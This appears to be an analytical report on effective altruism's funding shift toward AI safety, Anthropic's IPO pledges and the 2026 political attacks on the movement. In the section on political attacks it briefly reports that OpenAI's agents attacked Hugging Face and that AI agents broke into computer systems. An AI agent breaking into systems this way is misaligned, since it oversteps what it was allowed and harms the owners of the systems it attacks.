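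Most of these changes take time. If AGI arrives in two years, the staff of an organisation that began with a clear purpose will probably still remember it, and hiring capable people who have never compared causes may be worthwhile. If it arrives in fifteen, most of the staff may have joined after the founders left. As a remedy, the essayist proposed that people in AI safety keep attending EA events, talking to student groups and weighing their work against the suffering in factory farms or the deaths of children from disease. Several researchers already did this while working full-time on AI, and the essayist thought it was easier for them than for organisations that needed to appeal to a wider range of partners.

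## What concentration on AI has meant for other causes, 2019–2026

EA-linked spending on AI safety has grown much faster than spending on other causes since 2024, but spending on global health has grown too. Animal welfare and the smaller catastrophic risks are more vulnerable to a shift towards AI because they have fewer funders. People and attention may have moved further towards AI than money has, and any resulting harm to other causes is harder to measure.

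### Spending by cause

In November 2026, CEA's chief executive, Zach Robinson, told the news agency AFP that AI safety gets the most emphasis in EA, but that global health and development had received much more money for many years (*Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026). Figures from the two largest funders suggest that he was right about 2024 and 2025, but the gap has since narrowed a great deal.

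The first two rows of the table come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) and the third from GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026). The last row shows how much Coefficient set aside for grants that GiveWell recommends, including the sum in Coefficient's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). It overlaps with the third row because GiveWell's totals include grants that Coefficient pays for.

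| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient: AI safety, security and field building | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
| Coefficient: biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million so far |
| GiveWell: global health | $397 million | $427 million | about $1 billion expected |
| Coefficient's commitment to GiveWell's recommendations | $100 million | $100 million | $1 billion |

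In 2024, GiveWell alone directed more than twice as much to health as Coefficient committed to AI. The comparison for 2025 should also include Coefficient's other health grants. Moore's *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026) estimated that about 35 per cent of Coefficient's money went to global health in 2025, or some $350 million out of just over $1 billion. GiveWell's total also includes around $128 million of Coefficient's money. Counting that money once leaves about $650 million for health, nearly twice the $351 million for AI.

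Moore, who works at Giving What We Can, made these estimates with help from Claude and called them rough. They divide the giving of 2025 as follows:

| | All EA-linked funders | Coefficient | All except Coefficient | All except Coefficient and GiveWell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Global health** | 50% | 35% | 70% | 40% |
| **Catastrophic risks, including AI** | 30% | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| **Animal welfare** | 10% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
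| **Climate change** | 5% | – | 10% | 20% |
| **Other or unknown** | 5% | 5% | 5% | 10% |

Many of GiveWell's 35,000 or more donors may have no other connection with EA, which is a possible reason to exclude them. Robinson's claim is weakest if one does so and looks only at Coefficient, which gave about as much to AI as to health in 2025. But the smaller funders in the last column still gave about twice as much to health as to all catastrophic risks combined.

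The gap between health and AI funding looks much smaller in 2026. If Coefficient's health grants outside GiveWell stay at their 2025 level of roughly $220 million, the two funders will give health about $1.2 billion, compared with more than $1 billion for AI. Health keeps its lead largely because Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion in July, an increase Coefficient described as a one-off surge.

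Health's lead is clearer over the longer period. By late 2025, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz had given more than $4 billion, and the largest share had gone to global health, according to Forbes India. The Malaria Consortium alone had received $308 million.

### Whether AI took money from other causes

The trend before 2024 is harder to establish. Jacco (2025), in *Historical EA funding data*, first concluded that EA grantmaking had fallen steadily since 2022 and that funding for AI was crowding out funding for health. Readers pointed out that Open Philanthropy's public database might be missing as much as half of its catastrophic-risk grants for 2025, and that GiveWell expected to grant far more that year than the post assumed. Jacco added new data and withdrew some of the conclusions.

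One commenter compared 2022 with 2024 because the 2025 figures were incomplete. Over those two years, funding fell by 9 per cent for global health, 13 per cent for longtermist work and 23 per cent for animal welfare. Longtermist work includes AI safety, so a simple transfer of money from health to AI can't explain the fall in health funding.

Extra grants for AI have to come from other causes if the total budget is fixed, but not necessarily if it is growing. Berger (2025) wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, had been nearing the level of spending its founders intended. But Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that by December 2025 the foundation's available assets had risen roughly 50 per cent in two years. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) acknowledged that Good Ventures still faced some "zero-sum budget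 decisions" between worldviews, although nearly every fund had a larger budget for 2026.

Coefficient's spending on AI rose by $183 million between 2024 and 2025. At GiveWell's estimate of about $5,500 to save a child's life with bednets, that increase could have saved some 33,000 lives, if charities could have expanded that far at the same cost. People who think AI safety is the better use of the money will accept this loss, but spending totals don't show it, because spending on health also rose.

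### Global health after the American aid cuts

The biggest shock to global health in 2025 came when the United States government froze aid payments, ordered programmes to stop work and ended projects. In response, GiveWell approved 25 grants worth $53 million, more than half of it for malaria prevention. By mid-2026 it had granted around $50 million more to fill gaps in family planning, HIV treatment and malaria prevention, according to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026).

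The cuts made an extra dollar for health more valuable, because private donors could use it to sustain working programmes that governments had stopped funding, instead of having to look for something else to fund. GiveWell thought needs had grown after the cuts and would keep growing.

EA's donors could rescue particular programmes but not replace the lost aid. By one estimate, the world spent nearly $70 billion on health aid in 2021, so a 1 per cent fall would remove about $700 million, slightly more than Coefficient and GiveWell together gave to health in 2025. Even if all of EA's AI money had gone to health, it would have covered only a small part of a large cut.

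There is little sign that the movement's interest in AI prevented GiveWell from responding. GiveWell raised $616 million in 2025, 49 per cent more than in 2024. Individual donors, including family foundations, gave $516 million of the 2025 total. GiveWell's research team grew from 38 people to 79 in two years.

GiveWell reported that funding for its top charities, which include the Against Malaria Foundation, fell from $302 million to $125 million in 2025. It attributed the fall to what those charities needed that year, not to a lower opinion of them, and its grants to other health programmes more than tripled. The fall therefore does not by itself show that global health was neglected.

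The much larger sums of 2026 will do less good per dollar. Coefficient used to require its health grants to save a year of healthy life for every $50 or so, but now accepts $100. GiveWell also lowered its cost-effectiveness threshold, which it estimated might allow $90 million of grants it would otherwise have turned down. Extra money for AI safety is likely to do less good per dollar too, because Coefficient's spending there is on course to reach six times its 2024 level.

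### Animals and the smaller risks

Animal welfare depends on Coefficient much more than global health does. Coefficient and GiveWell moved about 80 per cent of all EA-linked money in 2025. This suggests a total of roughly $1.6 billion, including about $600 million from donors other than Coefficient. Moore's percentages then imply that Coefficient supplied around three quarters of the money for animal welfare but less than half of the money for global health.

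If Coefficient cut its animal budget of about $100 million by a third, animal welfare would lose about a quarter of its EA-linked funding. The $9.9 million that CEA's Animal Welfare Fund raised in 2025 would cover less than a third of that loss. Global health would be less vulnerable to a similar cut, because the Gates Foundation, Wellcome and Bloomberg Philanthropies also spend heavily on it.

The 23 per cent fall between 2022 and 2024 suggests that the danger is real, but the figure comes from one commenter's reading of incomplete databases, and another commenter had heard that a new funder was entering the field. Coefficient has since said that it is significantly increasing its giving to farm animal welfare in 2026. It also divides its money among worldviews, which partly protects funding for animals from a high estimate of the value of AI work.

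Animal welfare campaigners were still winning commitments in 2025, when France's largest chicken producer and Germany's largest retailer promised better conditions for chickens. Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) estimated that the two promises would affect about 165 million birds a year. Because such commitments follow years of campaigning, a recent loss of funding might not show in the results for some time.

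The clearest reports of organisations shrinking concern groups that work on catastrophic risks other than AI. A commenter on Jacco's post said that ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global disaster, had to downsize massively, and that two research centres on existential risk also became smaller. Jacco's quick analysis found that Open Philanthropy's spending on these risks was about the same as in earlier years, but the analysis left out several funders. The commenter's examples are evidence that some groups shrank, but not that they did so because funding moved to AI safety. Work on pandemics has done much better, with Coefficient's biosecurity grants growing fivefold between 2024 and 2026.

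### Converts and newcomers

AI safety's share of the movement can rise without anyone leaving another cause. Suppose 400 people work on global health and 100 on AI safety. If 300 newcomers join AI safety, its share rises from 20 to 50 per cent, but 400 people still work on global health. If 150 of the global health workers switch instead, AI safety's share also reaches 50 per cent, but global health loses more than a third of its people.

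Some people who doubted the focus on AI have changed their views, and some have moved from other causes to AI work. Alexander Berger, who now runs Coefficient Giving, spent most of his time there on global health and American policy and was at first sceptical that AI work was as important as his colleagues thought. For several years he expected AI progress to slow, but he now sees continued fast progress as the default. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher, told AFP that he had found EA's turn to AI "a little bit off-putting" but later decided he had been wrong. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, now works at the AI company Anthropic.

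Other people began with AI safety. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student project that became the MATS training programme. The first MATS group had five fellows. MATS now takes around 100 people at a time, several times a year, and reports that over 80 per cent of its former participants work full-time in AI safety and security. Many of them may never have considered a career in global health, so other causes didn't necessarily lose them.

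Members who are more involved care more about AI, but the EA Survey can't show how much of this is due to persuasion and how much to unconvinced people leaving. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people over time or ask them which cause they used to favour.

A loss for malaria charities may be a gain for the world if it happens because members hear good arguments and change their minds. But if people who care about malaria leave because they feel out of place, EA loses their help and the remaining members look more united than they would otherwise.

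### How other causes could lose people

When 80,000 Hours turned to AI in 2025, it stopped most new research on other careers. Other advisers have since gained money. Moore reported that Coefficient's fund for effective giving and careers has grown from about $10 million a year to $30 million. Its grantees include Probably Good, High Impact Medicine and High Impact Professionals. The increase is about twice what 80,000 Hours spent in 2024, although some of it will pay for fundraising. It is still unclear how many people missed careers in other causes because the advice changed.

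AI safety may also be drawing away people who would have founded charities in other causes. Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind seeks people to start ambitious AI safety organisations, while its *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) offers between $200,000 and more than $50 million to people who will run new funds for particular health and wellbeing problems. Coefficient also named a shortage of ready plans and leaders as a possible obstacle to spending new money well. This suggests that founders are scarce, but it has not been shown that AI safety caused the shortage in other causes.

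The evidence of competition for senior staff is stronger. Coefficient has to recruit people who could earn millions of dollars a year working on safety at AI companies, so Berger was considering higher pay. But the long-serving employees whose departure he regretted in 2025 had worked on AI strategy, so other causes didn't lose them. Berger's team also hired prominent people for its work on economic growth in poor countries and on housing and science policy. Moves such as Karnofsky's show that global health can lose leaders to AI, but not that it is losing more than it gains.

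The evidence that some newcomers find no place in the movement is mainly testimony. The organisers in Israel, for example, reported seeing people leave disappointed by conferences about AI and biosecurity. This is direct evidence that it happens, but not of how often. People who leave after one event seldom answer surveys, and those who stayed, such as Brandes, can't speak for them.

AI safety programmes also turn away many applicants. MATS, for example, accepts only 4 to 7 per cent. Some of those rejected could do useful work on pandemics or animal welfare if someone suggested it. A broad movement is better placed to make that suggestion than a programme devoted to AI, but only if it stays in touch with the rejected applicants.

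### What Anthropic's people have promised

Concern about AI could instead bring other causes more money than it takes from them. Anthropic, whose founders include several people with early links to EA, sold shares to the public in November 2026. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reported that the stock market debut valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have said they will give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. By comparison, all EA-linked funders together gave about $1.6 billion in 2025.

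The company has made promises of its own. It has set aside 5 per cent of its shares for a Public Benefit Fund, and it will add to employees' donations of shares. For each share that a longer-serving employee gives, the company will give three, and it will match newer employees' gifts one for one. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* relays estimates from the news site TechCrunch:

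| | Estimated value |
|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $80 billion |
| Employees' pledges | $23 billion |
| Company's matching gifts | $53 billion |

The founders' pledge is largely additional to these sums. None of the totals is a forecast of how much EA's causes will receive. The Public Benefit Fund is meant to increase AI's benefits for humanity, and its first commitment was $200 million to study AI's effects on workers. The company may also use the fund to pay groups of people directly. Employees can choose their own charities, and TechCrunch's interviews suggested that much of their money would go to AI safety and organisations associated with EA.

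The known payments are tiny by comparison, and few have gone to those causes. Anthropic gave $50 million to the city of San Francisco. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported that the company had earlier given $20 million to a group that backs political candidates who support AI safety regulation. Anthropic and the Gates Foundation have made at least one pledge to global health, committing $200 million to programmes that use Claude in health and farming, according to Observer.

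Most of the employees' money can't arrive yet because many of them aren't allowed to sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some will put shares into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts from which a donor recommends grants later, so a charity could wait years after the donation for any money. The founders' pledges are voluntary and revocable, as Canelakes (2026) emphasised in *'Voluntary, revocable'*.

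### Who would benefit

Peter Singer told Pollard that the new wealth was a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty. Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford and a critic of EA, would rather Anthropic's employees spent it on improving their own industry, because they understand it and know much less about poor countries. His argument is a reason for donors to rely on people with experience of health programmes, but a weak reason to avoid funding health, since donors can pay a charity to distribute bednets without knowing how to do it themselves.

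Donations from AI company employees also cause more problems for AI safety than for global health. An organisation that inspects Anthropic's models may find it hard to criticise Anthropic if the company's staff fund it, a conflict that malaria charities don't face. METR, which evaluates AI systems, refuses donations from AI companies and their executives. Donors may also avoid groups that want to stop AI development, a concern Transformer discussed while disclosing that its own main funder is Coefficient. A large windfall could therefore leave parts of AI safety short of money too.

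Global health has already benefited from the expectation of future wealth. Coefficient Giving said it raised its commitment to GiveWell mainly because it expected Good Ventures and others to give more to health in the future. If donors will soon be able to fund all the cheapest ways of saving lives, a funder does more good by spending its money now. Organisations also need time to hire and expand before they can use larger grants.

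Concern about AI contributed as well. Coefficient and Good Ventures expect that advanced AI, if the transition goes safely, could make the world much richer and reduce the need for health aid. That is a reason to spend a fixed health budget sooner, so a programme that receives more in 2026 may receive less in 2032.

The stronger argument that concern about AI increases total giving starts with Anthropic. Moskovitz invested in the company in 2021, when it was small and presented itself as focused on safety. Forbes India reported that the stake was worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025 and that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, had moved it into a non-profit vehicle so that any large return could go to philanthropy. Several of Anthropic's founders were also interested in effective giving long before they were rich. People who were drawn to AI partly by worry about its dangers may therefore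 end up funding other causes, such as vaccines.

Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the value of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. If 5 per cent of that went to EA's causes, their funding would more than double from its 2025 level. However, very rich people often put off their intended giving for years.

### What happens if AI shares fall

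The value of the Anthropic founders' pledge depends on the company's share price. On 20 November 2026, the shares fell back close to their offer price of $83 before closing at $88.91, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*. The difference between those two prices changes the value of the pledge by about $8 billion, five times what all EA-linked funders gave in 2025. A 60 per cent fall from the offer price would cut the pledge from $112 billion to about $45 billion.

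The company's matching gifts would lose value at the same rate. If an employee gives 1,000 shares with a three-for-one match, the charity receives 4,000 shares, worth $332,000 at the offer price. They would be worth $166,000 if the price halved before the gift.

Coefficient Giving described the future money for global health and wellbeing as the product of three uncertain values: what the assets will be worth, how much of them donors will soon give away, and how much of that will go to these causes. If each value is half as large as expected, the causes will get an eighth of the expected money, and if each is 50% larger, they will get more than three times the expected amount. Coefficient thought the money was as likely to far exceed its expectations as to be low or zero.

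That range makes planning difficult for charities that expand in advance. If GiveWell's other donors kept giving $516 million a year and Coefficient returned to its original $175 million, GiveWell would have about $690 million for programmes that had grown to need $1 billion. Some would have to shrink or find other money. Coefficient accepts this risk and hopes that other funders will take over.

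*Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026) took a more worried view, because the two largest funders in EA now depend on the same volatile source of wealth. Its author runs a global health fund that could gain if donors looked beyond GiveWell, and disclosed this conflict of interest. The warning is reasonable, but GiveWell is less exposed than Coefficient because tens of thousands of other donors provided most of its income in 2025. Animal charities have more to fear from a fall in that wealth, since they rely so heavily on Coefficient.

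A commenter on the same post expected the shortage to move from money to people. The commenter argued that if billions of dollars arrive, EA will need more ideas for using them and more people able to run large projects, and saw this as a reason to fund general community building. Coefficient's search for people to run health funds supports the prediction that such people will be scarce. The case for community building depends on whether EA groups can produce them for causes other than AI.

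## Public attention and political attack in 2026

In September 2026, when most of Anthropic's promised wealth had yet to arrive, Trump administration officials began attacking effective altruism by name. They blamed the movement for public alarm about AI and for calls to slow AI development. Few Americans knew anything about EA, so many who heard of it that autumn would have first learned of it as one side in a fight over AI policy.

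### How EA became a target

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had made the accusation ten months earlier. In November 2025, Roytburg (2025) reported that Sacks blamed distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex", his name for a shadow network of effective altruists.

Events in 2026 gave the charge a much larger audience. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post had drawn 170 million views by the time DataRepublican, an online investigator hostile to EA, wrote about it in *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*. On 12 September, Dario Amodei called for slower development, and the heads of rival companies backed him.

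The administration responded within days. On 14 September, Trump told Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, that fears of an AI takeover were a hoax. By the next day, the Defense Department had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, had told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. On 17 September, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described an effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

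A memo attacking EA then circulated in the White House. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026), citing Axios, reported that the memo called the movement catastrophist, globalist and sectarian. According to AFP, the memo also accused EA of preferring to save "shrimp over families".

Press coverage ranged from insults to long explanations. The New York Post called EA a "wacky cult". The Economist put EA on its cover in early October, and the Hindustan Times also ran the accompanying leader, under the title *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*. In late November, a French journal published Puel (2026), *Qu'est-ce que l'altruisme efficace ?*, an explainer with an estimated reading time of 32 minutes.

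### What the critics object to

The administration's main complaint was that the outlook associated with EA would slow the United States down and make it fall behind China. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, also pointed to a financial motive, since a slowdown could hurt a stock market that AI shares had lifted. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused EA of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to pressure the military. His department was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to allow some military uses of its models.

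Conservative writers had a deeper objection. The Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism* calls EA a secular cult that ranks usefulness above family, God, country and truth. It cites Peter Singer's views on infanticide, which had also troubled EA's organisers in Germany, and a 2015 article by William MacAskill and Amanda Askell on killing predators to reduce animal suffering. Askell now works as a philosopher at Anthropic, so critics could use the article to connect a leading AI company directly to an unpopular idea.

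These critics are right that EA asks people to give less weight to nearness and species than most people do, but that has no bearing on whether an AI system is safe. Someone who doesn't care about shrimp can still want the government to test powerful models before their release. In May 2026, Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, signed a letter asking for such tests.

Vice President JD Vance, quoted in The Blaze's *‘Don’t be evil’ may be dead, but ‘don’t be Frankenstein’ is alive* (2026), made a more awkward point for EA by telling people who thought they were building Frankenstein to stop. Holly Elmore, from inside the movement, had similarly criticised it for supplying staff to companies whose products it feared. According to The Economist, effective altruists had probably sped up AI by helping to start rival laboratories. This criticism applies to EA's strategy on AI but not to its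 work on malaria.

The Economist also praised the movement's early predictions about AI and said its opponents found it "easier to play the nerd than the ball". But it worried that a small group, sure of its moral calculations, might come to control a very powerful technology. From the left, The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* argued that EA gives the very rich a moral excuse for gathering wealth and power, though it accepted that the movement's humbler members often fund worthy projects.

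### The charge of coordinated influence

The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, made the most detailed accusation. It claimed that effective altruists had planned a campaign to win public support for a compulsory slowdown, and had used the attack on Hugging Face to carry it out.

They began with the speed of the response. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, two congressmen, one from each party, introduced AI bills; both men had taken donations from Anthropic. On 28 July, 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter calling for a slowdown, with help from two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. A month later, METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page investigation of the attack. The writers connected all four organisations to EA through old EA Forum accounts, a talk at a 2016 conference, former jobs, shared donors and past romances.

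Their most suggestive evidence concerns Coxon. His X account was less than a week old and had no followers. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted. Of the three accounts that shared the post within 15 minutes, one belonged to Encode's general counsel and another to the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo.

Coxon had clearly arranged his announcement with a newspaper, and some allies may well have known about it in advance, but that is ordinary publicity work. The writers cited no message, instruction or payment showing that an EA organisation asked him to resign or planned the wider sequence of events. They inferred a plan from personal ties and timing.

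Personal ties are weak evidence in such a small field. Suppose 80 per cent of the people qualified to investigate the Hugging Face attack have some link to EA. If someone picked three of them without considering EA, all three would have a link about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51 per cent). Some of the links are thin. The writers tied one of Guidelight's leaders to FTX because he had worked at Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from FTX's charitable fund, but he worked there in 2024 and 2025, well after FTX collapsed. Sam Altman, who endorsed Amodei's essay within hours, had publicly broken with EA.

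The writers' claims about money were better supported. A few donors fund many of the organisations that warned the public, so readers should treat those organisations' reports as less than fully independent. Most of the donors' names were public, but a viewer watching a television interview would be unlikely to look them up.

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used government records to describe an earlier case. Jason Matheny, who advised President Biden in 2021 and 2022, used a little-known law to hire staff who later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. Matheny and the staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major Anthropic investor. Those records are better evidence of influence than a list of forum accounts, but the hiring happened four years before Coxon resigned.

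### What a shared reputation does to each cause

Critics used EA's research on animals to discredit its members' views on AI. DataRepublican cited work by Rethink Priorities and read it as giving three chickens or 32 shrimp the same moral weight as one human. DataRepublican acknowledged that the researchers had warned against treating these figures as exchange rates, but still concluded that effective altruists are not necessarily humanity's advocates.

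Opponents can also avoid discussing a proposal by labelling it EA ideology. Worry about AI extended beyond the movement and into the Trump administration. The Daily Beast's *Major White House Split Leaks as Aides Freak Out*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, his Treasury secretary, had been meeting almost daily with colleagues who wanted stronger safeguards. Sacks opposed them and kept ties to a venture capital firm with large AI investments. Once EA had become a term of abuse in Washington, officials on Wiles's side had to avoid sounding like effective altruists.

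Work on poverty and animals suffers in a different way. Singer co-founded Profit for Good in 2025 to persuade companies to donate at least a tenth of their profits. When the Associated Press interviewed him about it in December 2026, he had to answer a question about the administration's attacks on EA and AI. He called the idea that EA is all about AI safety a "complete mischaracterization". La Nación also ran the interview, under the title *Peter Singer, a champion of effective altruism, brings his giving movement*.

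The attacks could also spread to giving in general. Hot Air's *Do Altruists Make the World a Better Place?* (2026) moved from EA to foreign aid, climate spending, population control and the ban on the pesticide DDT, which it blamed for malaria deaths. EA had little to do with most of these, and its best-known charities fight malaria. So far these attacks are examples of guilt by association, and they don't show that health or animal charities have lost donors.

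The association with EA can also help AI safety, because effective altruists can point to their movement's record on poverty. Singer cited this record in his newsletter post *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (Jamil, 2026) and in a newspaper column, *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*. Both credit donors who follow GiveWell's advice with saving an expected 340,000 lives. However, the post puts the money involved at $1.4 billion and the column puts it at more than $2.6 billion, a discrepancy that opponents could cite as carelessness.

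Singer also told the Associated Press that AI safety is not the majority element of EA. A month earlier, CEA's Zach Robinson had accepted that it gets the most emphasis. Both statements can be true, but they give different impressions of the movement.

### Whether separate names would have helped

Several organisations had already tried working under names that didn't mention EA, but a student newspaper traced the connections of two of them, Guidelight and Encode, to EA. Amodei has said he isn't part of EA, according to The Standard, but critics associated him with it through his family, friends and colleagues. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky.

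Humans First went further and presented itself as part of Trump's own political movement. In May 2026, the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* described the group's origins in EA. Humans First produced Bannon's letter, which more than 60 figures loyal to Trump signed. Its name, or the people it had recruited to speak for it, evidently helped it reach conservatives whom an EA group would have struggled to approach. But this also let opponents allege concealment. One critical account quoted in the Examiner article claimed that the AI safety movement had hired half a dozen Republican lobbyists and firms to give it "cover".

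The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to build AGI, drew similar suspicion when it offered religious groups grants of $30,000 to $300,000 for projects on AI. The Dossier's *The Missionaries of AI Doom* treated the grants as an attempt to buy access to congregations. The institute had announced them openly, so the complaint was more about the source of the money than about secrecy.

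Using a different name from effective altruism therefore gives AI safety little protection against opponents who trace its funding. To withstand that scrutiny, the field would also need its own donors and leaders. That would be hard while Coefficient Giving funds both CEA and much of the AI safety field, and some organisations would lose most of their budget if they refused its money.

Even fully separating AI safety from effective altruism might not have prevented a political fight. Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) quotes posts in which Trump compared people who fear AI to climate campaigners and called both causes hoaxes, a comparison that didn't depend on EA. Companies that stood to lose from regulation would still have opposed it, and officials would still have worried about China. Separation would probably have done more for animal and health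 charities, because critics of AI regulation would have had less reason to bring up shrimp welfare.

### How many people know what EA is

Surveys overstate familiarity with EA because some people claim to recognise terms they have never encountered. In one set of results, 8 per cent of respondents said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had made up. To correct for this, researchers at Rethink Priorities first ask people to choose the terms they have heard of from a list, then ask those who chose EA whether they have at least a basic understanding of what it means. They also apply further checks.

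The corrections make a large difference. The 2022 figures below come from *How many people have heard of effective altruism* and *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA*, and the 2025 figures come from Rethink Priorities' *Wave 2 of Pulse*.

| Survey of US adults | Sample | Claimed to have heard of EA | Estimate after checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 6,130 | 19% | 2.6% at most |
| February–April 2025 | about 5,600 | 12% | 1–2% |

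The researchers suspected that even 2.6 per cent was too high. The fall between the surveys may reflect stricter checks as much as any real change, but both surveys suggest that very few Americans knew what EA was before the attacks.

This makes opinions of EA hard to measure. One or two per cent of 5,600 people is only 56 to 112 respondents. If 60 per cent of a group of 56 like EA, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points. Earlier findings that people who know EA mostly view it favourably therefore rest on small groups, which may include many people who looked into EA because it appealed to them.

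The most quoted result from the autumn has the same problem. Singer, citing The Economist, wrote that most people familiar with EA's tenets support it, but he didn't give the sample or the question. Someone who agrees with a short description of EA's principles may not have heard of the movement, and may change their mind after reading a claim that it prefers shrimp to families.

Far more people worry about AI than know about EA. Forlini cited a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. If 2 per cent of adults knew of EA, and all of them were worried, they would still make up only about 3 per cent of the worried group. EA may have influenced the others through researchers and journalists.

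Forlini also noted that opposition to AI seemed to have grown since the administration's campaign began. During that time, people were also hearing about Coxon's resignation and AI agents breaking into computer systems, so the growth doesn't show that the campaign backfired.

The attacks have made more people aware of EA. In Cotton-Barratt's model, their lasting effect depends on whether those people come to like it. Repeating the 2025 survey questions would help show whether they do, especially if the new survey also asked where people first heard of the movement.

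### Which wording persuades

The evidence on wording is older and more limited. The tests MacAskill cited in 2022 found that messages about extinction and future generations worked about equally well, but nobody told the respondents that the messages came from a group accused of being a cult.

A useful new experiment would separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the EA label. Researchers could show three groups the same proposal, such as testing powerful models before release, and justify it to one group by EA's principles, to another by concern for future generations and to the third by the danger to people alive today. Half of each group would also read that effective altruists had funded the proposal. If the label lowered support in all three groups, changing the argument wouldn't prevent that loss of support.

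Such a test would need about 1,570 people for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points when support is near half. Six versions would require roughly 9,400 people, well above the number in either awareness survey. Analysing Republicans and Democrats separately would require even more.

### Explaining everything or talking about one thing

CEA responded to the attacks by trying to explain EA more openly. Robinson told AFP that EA's ideas were "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret them. He saw the attention as a chance to do better, because people were now curious. He also said the movement was growing again and cited attendance at its New York conference in October. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, thought it was good that EA has no single leader or spokesperson, though he admitted that this sometimes means its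 story doesn't get told.

This continued CEA's move away from its old caution about the media. The difficulty Vaughan described in 2017 remains, since the French explainer took half an hour to read, while the memo's insult was only three words long. But CEA had much less to lose by answering, because refusing to talk would no longer keep EA out of the news.

Two months before the attacks, an essay that suited neither camp's instincts urged AI safety advocates to say less about other issues. It compared them to an astronomer who has found an asteroid with a 50 per cent chance of hitting Earth in 2035, and who posts about zoning reform between appearances to warn the public. Her views on zoning may be right, but people will start to wonder how seriously she takes the asteroid.

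The author thought AI safety advocates should engage in politics, because they have to argue about regulation, treaties and control of computing power, but advised them to stay silent in public on everything else, including immigration, housing and the Middle East. Each unrelated opinion puts off some people who might have supported AI safety, and does nothing to help the cause. Republicans held the White House and Congress, so advocates needed Republican allies.

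The author cited climate change as a warning. Campaigners had appealed to everyone's interest in a livable planet, but industries that stood to lose money worked to make the issue look left-wing. In the author's view, campaigners helped them by taking up many other left-wing causes. A commenter thought this was too simple, because close to half the prospective voters of Reform UK, a right-wing British party, favour action on climate. AI might divide people who trust international agreements from those who put their own country first, rather than left from right.

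Another reader thought the AI safety movement should join the left instead of courting both sides. The reader argued that people who distrusted business more would have been slower to work for AI companies and enter a race. The author replied that much of the left regards AI as a scam, which makes it a poor ally for people who expect AI to transform the world. The author also named several Republicans, including Senator Josh Hawley, who were already worried about AI.

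The same reader feared that safety work would help a few powerful people control everyone else, and wanted the movement to talk about that more. The rule of keeping quiet about unrelated issues is hard to apply here, because many advocates think AI safety, concentrated power and the failure of countries to cooperate are parts of one problem. They would first have to agree on which issues are unrelated.

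The autumn's attacks supported the author's prediction that opponents would use unrelated opinions as ammunition. But the advice came late, since critics were quoting an article from 2015 and searching forum accounts from 2014, and being careful now can't undo those. Silence about funding would be worse, because the reports on Humans First show how easily opponents can present an undisclosed connection as a deception.

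AI safety organisations could follow the advice and still publish their donors' names, but CEA can't follow it because its purpose is to get people to compare causes, including ones that many voters find ridiculous. An AI safety researcher who speaks at CEA's conferences has to choose between the two approaches, and a critic can use a recording of the talk to make that choice largely ineffective.
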